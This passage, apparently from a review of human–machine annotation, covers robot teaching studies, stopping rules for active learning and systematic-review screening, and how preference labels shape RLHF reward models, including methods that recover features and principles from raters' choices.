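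These results are weaker evidence about annotation than they seem. The teacher in Dasgupta and colleagues' experiments was a program that already had all the correct labels, so it could spot every mistake without any work. An annotator has to read a complaint to tell whether the model's prediction is wrong, and by then she has done most of the work of labelling it. Dasgupta and colleagues also prove that a teacher who doesn't know the learner's method has to check or label every item, and they consider their procedure better suited to teaching machines than people.

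Information about the learner's uncertainty takes less effort to use. Suppose the screen shows whether all the cutoffs that fit the labels so far agree about a complaint. The annotator goes through the 1,000 complaints in random order and labels only those on which the cutoffs disagree. If the true cutoff is in the middle, she labels about 14 complaints on average and skips the rest without reading them. Skipping them is safe because the true cutoff is always among the candidates, so any label they all agree on is correct. Real classifiers do make confident errors, which an annotator would miss if she skipped every confident prediction.

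### How people choose examples

People who choose examples without any guidance fall well short of an ideal teacher. Cakmak and Thomaz (2010), in *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, had 24 people teach the robot Simon that a house is a pink triangle above a square. The shortest possible lesson has five examples:

1. Show Simon a house.
2. Show it another house with everything irrelevant changed, which means the size of both pieces and the colour of the square.
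3. Show it three objects that aren't houses, each of which differs from a house in one relevant feature.

The first house leaves 64 possible rules, including the one that accepts everything. The other house reduces these to eight, and each of the three objects that aren't houses then halves the number until one rule is left.

Only six of the 24 people got Simon to that point. They used about 11 examples on average, or 19 turns including their test questions. Nearly everyone started with a house, but only two people changed all the irrelevant features at once. About a third of the non-house objects were as informative as possible.

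In a second experiment, Cakmak and Thomaz had 20 people teach a simulated Simon two symbols. Before the second symbol, they asked half of the people to use as few examples and questions as possible, and gave the other half the ideal strategy in plain language. The request for efficiency hardly changed the kinds of example people gave, and Cakmak and Thomaz suspect that it led some people to stop too early.

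The strategy helped more. Over the first five examples, Simon's average F1 score was 0.72 for people who had the strategy and 0.52 for people who had only the request (p < .05), compared with 0.82 for an ideal lesson. Still, only one person in ten finished in five examples. Most people had trouble with the negative examples. For example, they would change a piece to one wrong colour and then to another, and Simon learned nothing new from the second change.

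A learner can choose those negative examples itself. In the 2011 study, Cakmak and Thomaz asked ten people to show Simon the two positive examples and then press an "Any questions?" button until Simon had no more queries. All ten taught the exact rule, using the minimum number of examples or close to it. Ten other people had the same button but no instructions about the first two examples, and their examples were much less informative on average.

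This division of labour works because only the teacher knows which features are irrelevant, so only she can safely change them all together. This is also why the large red square in the "red" example was a good choice for the teacher but a risky query for the learner.

Nobody has a five-step recipe for teaching a neural network to sort complaints, so the result may not carry over directly. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest a looser version in which people pick the starting examples and the program chooses the rest. The annotator might begin with student-loan complaints that differ as much as possible in lender, length and wording, which would also make it harder for the model to rely on a lender's name.

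### How often the learner should ask

Sharing control also requires settling who decides when the learner makes a query. In the experiment with 24 teachers described earlier, Cakmak and colleagues compared three ways of doing this.

| When Simon asked | What people liked | What people disliked |
|---|---|---|
| After every label | Teaching was easy and Simon learned fast | Too many questions, and a minor role for the teacher |
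| After an uninformative label, or when over 80% of possible examples were uninformative | A balance between teacher and robot | Questions that seemed to come at random |
| When the teacher invited questions | It felt natural and left the teacher in control | It took longer, and people could forget to ask |

Simon learned more accurately with all three than without queries, and the differences between the three weren't significant. Without queries, only six of the 24 people taught the exact rule. (The house lesson produced the same figure, and the two papers probably describe the same sessions, so this isn't independent evidence.)

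People felt significantly less in control when Simon asked a question after every label than with the other two arrangements. They rated it 4.46 on average, on a scale from 1 (complete control by the teacher) to 7 (complete control by Simon). When they had to choose between the other two arrangements, two-thirds preferred to invite the questions themselves.

People also showed some awareness of what Simon had learned. When Simon chose when to ask, most of the queries people declined were uninformative. People may have kept track of what it had learned, or simply tested it on the example it had requested. But the queries didn't save significant time, because people kept teaching after Simon had learned the rule.

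### Choosing from a map of the data

In the Simon studies, people had to imagine which examples would be useful. Bernard, Hutter and colleagues instead gave people a map of handwritten digit images in *Comparing Visual-Interactive Labeling with Active Learning*. Each dot represented an image, and similar images were close together. Sixteen people with experience in visualisation or data analysis clicked on the dots they wanted to add to the training set. The researchers compared the resulting models with those from 16 active learning strategies.

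| Accuracy after 20 labels | Two digits | Ten digits |
|---|---|---|
| People using the map | 96% | 42% |
| Active learning | 85% | 35% |
| Program that always picks the most useful image | Not reported | 70% |

The program in the last row tries every candidate with its correct label, which nobody could do in a real project. Its result shows how much both people and active learning strategies could still improve.

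The comparison covers only the first 50 labels, when active learning is weakest because its scores come from a model trained on very few labels. In a longer simulation, random choice did better than active learning until about the 50th label. The map also suits handwritten digits, which form fairly clear clusters, and complaints might not separate as neatly.

The people in this test didn't have to label anything, because the program supplied the correct label after each click. In another test, they had five minutes to choose and label as many images as they could. In one version, they could select a whole cluster and label it at once, and they labeled about 450 images on average. Active learning still produced more accurate models in the same time. Selecting images on the map was slow, and many people never labeled some of the digits.

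Bernard and colleagues also tested whether showing the model's state helps. One version of the map showed nothing about the model, while the other three used colours or outlines to show which digit the model predicted. With ten digits, the map without predictions did slightly better at the start, but the maps with outlines did best over the whole session. Everyone used the versions in the same order, from the least information to the most, so practice may explain part of the difference.

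When people could see the model's predictions, they tended to choose images where two predicted categories overlapped, or images far from the rest of their category. Without the predictions, they relied more on the layout of the data and picked images from the middle of dense clusters. A 2018 follow-up by Bernard, Zeppelzauer and colleagues, *Towards User-Centered Active Learning Algorithms*, found that strategies based on the data work well early on and strategies based on the model work better later. This makes sense, because the predictions of a model trained on ten labels are a poor guide to where it will make mistakes after 500. An annotation tool could therefore show a map of the data first and add the predictions once the model is reasonably good.

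### Rules for stopping

Annotators can stop too late or too early. In the dish-stacking study, people who got ordinary informative queries kept teaching long after the robot was ready. Simon's teachers overestimated its accuracy when it asked no questions, which encourages people to stop too soon. Trust in a model is also an unreliable guide to when to stop, as the census experiment showed.

A program can apply a fixed rule instead. Most rules use one of three kinds of evidence:

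| Evidence | Example of a rule | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Stop when the model gives every complaint in the pool a leading probability of at least 0.95 | None |
| Stability | Stop when fewer than 1% of predictions change over three rounds of retraining | None |
| Held-out sample | Stop when the model gets 90% of a random sample right | The whole sample |

Confidence and stability can be measured without extra labels, but both can be misleading even when the model has no large blind spot. If a two-category model's least confident prediction has a probability of 0.70, multiplying the model's log-odds by four, as in the earlier example, raises that probability to 0.97. The confidence rule would then end the labelling, although the predicted categories are all the same as before. Predictions can also become stable just because 20 new labels barely change a model that already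 has 2,000.

A confident but wrong model is a more serious problem. Suppose the pool holds 10,000 complaints, and 600 of them are about car loans from the lender that used to make only student loans. The model classifies all 600 as student loan complaints with a probability of 0.99 and gets everything else right. Uncertainty sampling has never queried any of the 600, so none of the labels collected so far reveal the error.

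The model is confident in all its predictions, so the confidence rule ends the labelling even though 600 predictions in the pool are wrong. The stability rule also ends it, because labelling other complaints doesn't change those 600 predictions. Neither rule detects the errors, because the program calculates confidence and stability without checking predictions against correct answers.

A random sample of 200 complaints would contain about 12 of the 600. The chance that it would contain none is less than one in 200,000. An annotator who labelled the sample would see the errors and probably notice that they all involved one lender, and she could use that to decide what to label next.

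Random samples are much less useful for finding rare errors, such as the undetected hate speech described earlier. If 20 of the 10,000 complaints were misclassified, a sample of 200 would miss all of them about two times in three, so a team that worries about such errors also needs a targeted search.

### How much a held-out sample can tell

Suppose the team draws 200 complaints at random before the active learning starts, labels them and never uses them for training. If the model gets 180 right, its estimated accuracy is 90%. The usual 95% margin of error is

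1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 200) = 0.042

so the true accuracy is probably between 86% and 94%. With 800 complaints the margin would be about 2 points, and with 3,500 it would be about 1 point.

A sample of 200 complaints can show whether a model is roughly good enough, but not whether the last batch of labels helped. If accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, the model has got only two more complaints right, which could easily be luck.

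Checking the sample after every batch and stopping the first time the score reaches 90% also tends to make the final score too high. A model with a true accuracy of 88% has a better than one-in-five chance of getting at least 180 out of 200 right, and repeated checks give it several chances to reach that score by luck. The team can avoid this by checking less often, or by keeping a second random sample for one final test.

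The sample also uses 200 labels that the model is never trained on. That is a large share of a 500-label budget, which may be why some teams stop when the money runs out.

### Screening documents for systematic reviews

The decision to stop matters a great deal in systematic reviews, which try to collect every study on a question, such as whether a treatment works. A database search often returns thousands of records, and reviewers have to read each title and abstract to decide whether the study is relevant. Many tools now train a model on the reviewers' decisions and show them the most promising records first. If the ranking is good, reviewers can stop before reading every record.

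Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, \`Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, point out that screening differs from active learning in the usual sense. The program shows people the records most likely to be relevant rather than those it is least sure about, and the aim is to find the relevant records rather than to build a good classifier. As in usual active learning, though, annotators have to decide when to stop without seeing what the model has missed.

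Repke and colleagues tested 15 stopping methods on 81 real sets of screening decisions. The sets averaged 3,600 records, about 5% of them relevant. In half of the simulations, reviewers could have found 99% of the relevant records by reading at most 49% of all records, but a real team doesn't know when it has reached that point.

Most of the methods either stopped too early or saved much less work than they could have. Only CMH, a statistical test of whether the reviewers have missed their target, reliably reached the required share of relevant records, and it tended to stop late. Another method, which estimates the number of relevant records from the model's scores, usually avoided stopping too early, but it never stopped at all in about half of the simulations.

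Many of the early stops happened during a long run of irrelevant records that came before another group of relevant ones. Repke and colleagues suspect that the ranking model gets stuck on one kind of relevant record until it comes across a different kind. If so, this is the same problem as with the 600 car-loan complaints, where the model confidently ranks an unfamiliar group too low and reviewers see no sign that the group exists.

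A simplified calculation shows why reviewers who follow a safe rule have to stop late. Suppose they have found 95 relevant records, have 2,000 left to read, and aim to find 95% of all the relevant ones. They have missed the target if six or more of the unread records are relevant. To rule this out with 95% confidence, they would have to read nearly 800 randomly chosen unread records and find none relevant.

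Reviewers often use simpler rules. *When to stop reviewing* (Kempny, Annac and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them in 35,000 simulated screenings of five sets of records, using ASReview, a widely available screening tool. The goal was to find every relevant study, which is stricter than a 95% target.

One rule uses a random sample to estimate how many relevant studies there are, and reviewers stop when they have found that many. It worked in only 2% of the simulations. In about 40%, the estimate was too high, so the reviewers would have read everything while looking for studies that didn't exist. In the other 58%, they would have missed at least one study, and in one simulation they would have missed 84.

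The reason is sampling error. If five of 100 sampled records are relevant, the best estimate for 10,000 records is 500, but the true number could plausibly be between about 160 and 1,130. A random sample can estimate a classifier's overall accuracy within a few points, but it is poor for counting rare items.

Another rule stops after a fixed number of irrelevant records in a row. The run had to be longer than the largest gap between two relevant studies, which averaged 2% of the records in one set and 31% in another. Kempny and colleagues describe a 2024 review with more than 35,000 records to screen that stopped after 100 irrelevant records in a row. The reviewers later checked the reference lists of the studies they had included and found relevant studies among the records they hadn't read.

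Under the third rule, reviewers stop after reading a fixed percentage of the records. On average, they would have had to read 2.9% of one set and 76.9% of another to find the last relevant study, so no single percentage would have suited both.

Despite these problems, teams often don't report how they decided to stop. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* (2025) looked at 96 published reviews in which a program had excluded records that nobody read. Of these, 57 didn't state the stopping rule, and only seven discussed the biases or limitations of excluding records this way. This is partly due to the tools. According to Repke and colleagues, only one of the major screening platforms has a statistical stopping rule built in, and some don't give users the information they need to apply one themselves.

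After a team stops labeling, it can check for relevant records it missed. For the *Systematic Evidence Map for the Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS) Universe*, reviewers read records until their tool estimated that they had found 95% of the relevant ones. They then trained a different kind of model on their decisions and used it to look for relevant records among the unread ones. The second model may find records the first one missed, but both learned from the same labels, so they may also miss some of the same records. Checking a random sample of the unread records doesn't depend on either model, but the sample would have to be large.

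Another option is to stop when the documents read so far contain enough information for a decision, even if some relevant ones are unread. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) propose two methods for this in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*. On reviews of medical diagnostic tests, the methods greatly reduced the amount of reading, and in most cases the conclusions were consistent with the full evidence. In the remaining cases, reviewers would need a way to tell that reading more might change their conclusion.

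## Preference labels for language models

Developers of language models rely heavily on preference labels. An annotator, whom companies often call a *rater*, reads a request and two answers and picks the better answer, usually without having to say what made it better. Unlike a reviewer's label marking a record as relevant, the resulting label doesn't specify what the model is supposed to learn.

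A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. The developer then trains the language model to write answers with high scores. Researchers call this procedure *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. A rater's choice therefore affects what the language model writes only after two rounds of training. Some other methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the choices.

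An annotator who compares a language model's answers is better informed in one respect than someone who sorts complaints, because she sees examples of the model's behavior. In the usual arrangement, which *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes, both answers are random samples from the language model in training, so they show her what it might do, as a robot's two movements do. But she can't tell from them how the reward model scores them, or what the language model would write for other requests.

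### From a choice to a score

Reward models typically use the formula that the robots used for pairs of movements. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the *Bradley–Terry model* gives the probability that a rater picks A as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the predicted probability that the rater picks A is 69%. Training widens the gap a little if she picks A, and narrows it by a bit more than twice as much if she picks B, because B's predicted probability was only 31%. Adding 5 to both scores wouldn't change these probabilities, so a single score doesn't show whether an answer is good.

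Suppose a borrower asks a chatbot how to stop her car-loan company from ringing her at work. Answer A is shorter, more polite and more accurate than answer B, and the rater picks it purely for its accuracy. A very simple reward model might add up these three features, with every weight starting at zero. Say A leads by two units on brevity and by one unit on each of the others. Training then raises each weight by

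step size × (1 − P(A over B)) × A's lead on that feature

With a step size of 0.2, brevity gets a weight of 0.2, and politeness and accuracy get 0.1 each, so half of the total weight is on brevity, which the rater didn't care about. In the next pair, answers C and D are equally polite, but C is two units shorter and one unit less accurate. The model now gives C a 57% chance of winning, even though the rater's only choice so far was based on accuracy.

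*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) points out that the standard model treats every difference between two options as an equally plausible reason for the choice. The text encoder in the paper's experiments represents each option by 4,096 numbers, so two options can differ in thousands of ways at once. People find some reasons more plausible than others. If a student picks Brown University over Penn State, we think of small classes, not of Brown coming first in the alphabet. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) proposes asking people about features as well as whole examples. Someone who says they picked a mushroom for its colour and shape may also be revealing that its weight doesn't matter to them.

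The second round of training can magnify a small mistake in the reward model. Suppose the reward model adds 0.1 to the score for every extra 50 words. If two otherwise equal answers differ by 50 words, the predicted probability that the longer one is preferred rises from 50% to 52.5%, which nobody would notice. But the language model can gain a full point by writing 500 more words, as much as from an improvement that wins 73% of comparisons. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point, which limits this drift but doesn't correct the reward model's mistake.

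### Choosing which answers to compare

A program can select the pairs instead of drawing them at random. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the idea that near-ties, pairs with almost the same score, are the most ambiguous and therefore worth a rater's time. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) recommends pairs that differ moderately in score and together cover many kinds of answer. It selects them by *Fisher information*, a measure of how precisely a rater's choice would determine the model's weights, calculated only for the network's last layer.

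A small calculation explains most of the apparent contradiction between the two recommendations. For a Bradley–Terry model with one feature and a weight of 1, the Fisher information of a comparison is d²p(1 − p), where d is the difference in score and p is the predicted probability that the higher-scoring answer wins.

| Difference in score | Predicted probability | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.0025 |
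| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 |

With one feature, a near-tie means the answers are nearly identical, so the choice between them provides almost no information. But answers with several features can differ a lot and still tie because their merits cancel out, as with answers C and D. If the rater picks the longer and more accurate D, one more training step of the same size undoes the earlier mistake, bringing the weight on brevity down to about zero and doubling the weight on accuracy.

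Pairs like this are also hard to judge, and as with other queries, the rater can't tell which of several differences the model is uncertain about. *Reviving The Classics* reports that labelling becomes more efficient when the program compares answers to different requests, but the purpose of such a question would be even harder for a rater to guess.

It is unclear whether developers who select pairs this way show their raters any of the model's uncertainty. The methods don't require it, since the program needs only the rater's choice. Tests of these methods often use existing data. *ActiveDPO* (2025), which selects data for a training method that has no separate reward model, reports results on existing collections of Reddit summaries and long answers to questions, and uses public reward models to grade the trained language models. Such a test can measure how well the selection works but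 not how much a rater would understand.

### Recovering principles from the choices

If raters can't see what their choices teach, a program could try to put it into words. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues start from a set of finished comparisons and look for a short list of principles, which they call a constitution, that would let a language model reproduce them. Their program works in five steps:

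1. A language model reads each pair and the choice, and proposes principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The program groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the comparisons, and the program counts how often the result matches the rater's choice.
5. The program drops principles that don't help or that rarely apply, and ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect matches.

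Findeis and colleagues first tried this on invented data, with 30 pairs in each set and known rules such as preferring cats to dogs. The recovered principles were often close to those rules. They then used AlpacaEval, which has 648 comparisons, each labelled by four people. They extracted principles from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. A language model that followed the principles agreed with people about as often as one told only to pick the better answer.

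We can learn little about the principles from that result alone, because the language model already shared most people's preferences and could have matched their choices without using the list. A harder test reversed all the labels. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices without principles and 66% with them. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles, so the score depends partly on how well a model follows instructions. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably do better. Even so, the list left about a third of the choices unexplained, and Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that a different list might fit the same data equally well.

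### Recovering features from the choices

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) distinguish what a set of comparisons could teach a model from what the choices actually favour, a distinction that would also be useful to raters. What the comparisons could teach depends on how the answers in each pair differ. If both answers are always equally formal, no number of choices can teach a model anything about formality.

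Their program converts each answer into numbers representing its content and subtracts one answer's numbers from the other's. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that represents data using a few active features, then describes each difference with about four of 32 features. A language model writes a short description of each feature, such as "uses emojis", based on five pairs in which the feature is strong. The program checks the description on 300 other pairs and discards it if it doesn't fit. A logistic regression then estimates how much each feature raises or lowers an answer's chance of being preferred, after adjusting for length.

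Movva and colleagues applied this to seven existing datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. These are some of the effects they found:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in the chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
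| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points |

The sustainability result is the most instructive for raters. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability wasn't relevant to the requests, so raters were apparently rejecting a digression. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centre or left. From these labels, a reward model could instead learn to mark down sustainability everywhere, including in answers to people who ask about it. A rater shown "you prefer answers that don't mention sustainability" would have a good chance of spotting the error.

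The features capture much of what raters respond to. They provide about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. Some raters in Community Alignment had written down the reasons for their choices. In 60% of 5,000 comparisons, at least one of the four active features matched the written reason, against 33% for four random inactive features. Both figures are approximate, because a language model judged the matches and people's accounts of their own reasons can be wrong.

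Developers can act on the features directly. In LMArena, votes against refusals often favoured unsafe answers, so Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where that feature was strongest. A small reward model's accuracy on safety questions rose from 9% to 46% (guessing would give 25%), with no measurable loss elsewhere. The raters had no part in this correction. The only people who judged the features' usefulness were three machine-learning researchers, who rated 41 of 47 as helpful.

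Both methods describe patterns in the choices, but a reward model trained on those choices may learn only some of the patterns. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) instead looks for features inside the reward model. One feature responds to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect, and another to structured analytical writing. This comes closer to showing what the reward model has learned, although a language model again writes the descriptions, which may be imprecise.

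### Letting people correct the inference

Wojtowicz and colleagues did show people what a program would infer from their choices. A language model first proposed reasons for choosing between pairs of options and condensed them into ten named dimensions, which for films included emotional depth, action and humour. The program linked each dimension to a direction in the encoder's 4,096 numbers, so it could translate a choice into words.

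In two preregistered experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films. Each person made 20 choices. About a third of them only made choices. Another third saw three inferences about themselves with each choice, for example that they love action, and could keep or remove each one. The rest could change an inference on a five-step scale from "skip" to "love". The program then fitted a model of each person's preferences and tested it on choices left out of the fitting.

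Restricting the model to the ten dimensions made it 8.1 percentage points more accurate on dilemmas and 6.8 points more accurate on films than restricting it to ten random directions. People's corrections had smaller effects on top of that:

| Type of correction | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Change on a scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

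The corrections helped most when the program had seen only a few choices. This makes sense, because each new choice rules out some possible reasons for the earlier ones.

People favored the preference profiles that included their corrections in all four cases, even the one where the corrections didn't improve accuracy. Someone's approval of a profile is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate. People who have just told a program that they love action films may also feel bound to pick them afterwards, which would make their corrections look more accurate than they were.

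The display shows which dimensions separate the two options most, but not, strictly speaking, the effect of a label. Participants in the experiments didn't predict the model's answers, so the experiments don't measure transparency directly.

It is uncertain whether the approach would work for people who rate chatbot answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues extracted 15 dimensions for these answers, including conciseness, clarity and depth, but tested them only on a computer. The dimensions covered 6% of the variation between answers, compared with about 15% for films and dilemmas. They also overlapped more, so a correction to one could partly duplicate a correction to another.

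### Estimating the influence of a choice

Influence functions, which estimate a label's effect without retraining, also apply to reward models. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, use them to estimate how each preference label affects the reward model's errors on a small set of trusted comparisons. They suspect a label is wrong if it increases those errors.

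Researchers tested whether influence estimates could identify biased labels in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They reversed about 7% of the labels to favour longer answers, or about 4% to favour flattering ones, and used a reward model with 8 billion parameters. They measured the chance that a reversed label gets a higher suspicion score than a normal one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Influence estimates reached 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery, while other scoring methods reached about 0.6.

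They also looked for mistakes in the original labels. People checked the 100 most suspicious choices and 100 random ones:

| Verdict | Most suspicious | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 47 | 13 |
| Correct label | 38 | 69 |
| Tie | 15 | 18 |

The method finds mistakes at more than three times the normal rate, but a rater who received these 100 cases as corrections could rightly object to at least 38 of them. The trusted set also determines what counts as a mistake. In this test, it contained only comparisons in which the shorter answer was better, so choosing a long answer could look harmful even when the request needed one.

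Min and colleagues then tried to use the estimates to guide a rater, in an experiment with two simulated people. "Alice" is an expert who has labelled 432 comparisons, and "Bob" is a novice who has labelled 8,218. Each scores an answer by a weighted sum of four ratings. Alice's weights are 1.04 for correctness, 0.46 for coherence, 0.47 for complexity and −0.33 for verbosity. If one answer is one point higher on correctness and the other is three points more verbose, Alice prefers the first by 1.04 + (3 × 0.33) = 2.03. If Bob had the same weights except for +0.5 on verbosity, he would prefer the second by (3 × 0.5) − 1.04 = 0.46.

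The program identified which of Bob's choices most helped or harmed predictions of Alice's choices, and adjusted his weights to separate the two groups. Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, but the reward model trained on his choices became only 2.2% more accurate. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a real novice couldn't change weights on command or take in thousands of influence scores, and they leave experiments with people to future work. A real novice might also disagree with Alice about how correct an answer is, which the simulation rules out.

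Speed would be less of an obstacle. Preparing 100,000 comparisons took about 11 hours, but the program could then calculate all the influence scores in a minute and a half. A tool could plausibly show raters a few of their most suspicious choices at the end of a week.

### What paid raters are told

Press reports from September 2026 give some idea of what raters currently know. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (404 Media), based on leaked documents, that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Anthropic confirmed to him that it also uses human review to improve its models.

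The contractors learn a good deal about how ChatGPT is supposed to behave. According to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, which summarises the investigation, they steer it towards less flattery, fewer emojis and more restrained language. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* gives the example that ChatGPT may write "I found some information" but shouldn't claim personal experience as a chef. A contractor summarises what the user wanted, compares four replies and notes at least three points that fit or don't fit the intended behaviour, according to Clubic's *Oui, il y a vraiment des humains chez OpenAI*. The contractor also rates each reply from 1 to 7 and justifies the choice in writing. If the training uses these written reasons, they could settle which feature a rating was about.

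Raters can't infer a model's progress from its target. A contractor may know that ChatGPT should flatter less without knowing whether last month's ratings made it flatter less or made it curt. One reviewer complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. A change might be a response to something the model had learned wrongly, but a rater who sees only the new rule can't tell.

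Companies also deliberately withhold some information from raters. A second article by Cox, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), describes instructions for contractors who check other contractors' work. Checkers who suspect that someone used AI to write an evaluation must not explain why, because people who know the signs can hide them more easily.

Some contractors see a good deal of the model's behaviour. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, an essay by circe, describes a friend's work for the data company Outlier. He gives a "black box" model a mathematics problem, finds the first wrong line in its reasoning and corrects it. The model then continues from the corrected line, and it usually takes up to three or four corrections to reach a sound solution. After each correction, the model is only continuing a text that now contains the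 right step. Any training on the corrections happens later, so the friend can't see what they taught the model, and it could make the same mistake on the next problem.

These are journalists' accounts and one second-hand essay, so they can't establish what raters in general are told. Practices probably differ between companies and even between projects.

### How much should raters know?

The best reason to withhold information about the reward model from raters is that developers want to know what people prefer without its influence. Raters who see which answer the model scores higher may anchor on that answer, especially when the two seem almost equally good.

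Sabotage is another reason not to show annotators how much each choice influences the model. One contractor told Cox about sometimes picking the worst answer on purpose, but doubted that it mattered because hundreds of other people rate too. A display of influence would tell a saboteur which choices matter, and the saboteur could then avoid detection by answering honestly everywhere else. A rater who wants a chatbot to share their politics could use the display in the same way.

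These objections apply mainly to predictions and influence scores that raters see *before* they choose. They are much weaker against a summary of what raters across a whole project have favoured so far. Such a summary would be little help to a saboteur, and it could reveal a misunderstanding like the one about sustainability, which no single comparison would show. It also suits the scale of the work, since some of the projects Cox describes may involve more than ten thousand contractors, and the effect of any one choice would usually be too small to display.

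A summary can still influence later choices. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators prefer paragraphs to bulleted lists, while most prefer lists. If the annotators in this minority read that the project favours lists, some might start choosing lists to fit in, and the developer would no longer see a real difference in taste. A project could reduce the risk by asking annotators only whether each feature is a good reason to prefer an answer, and by keeping a separate group who never see the summary. If the two groups' choices diverged, the developer would know that the summary was changing the labels.
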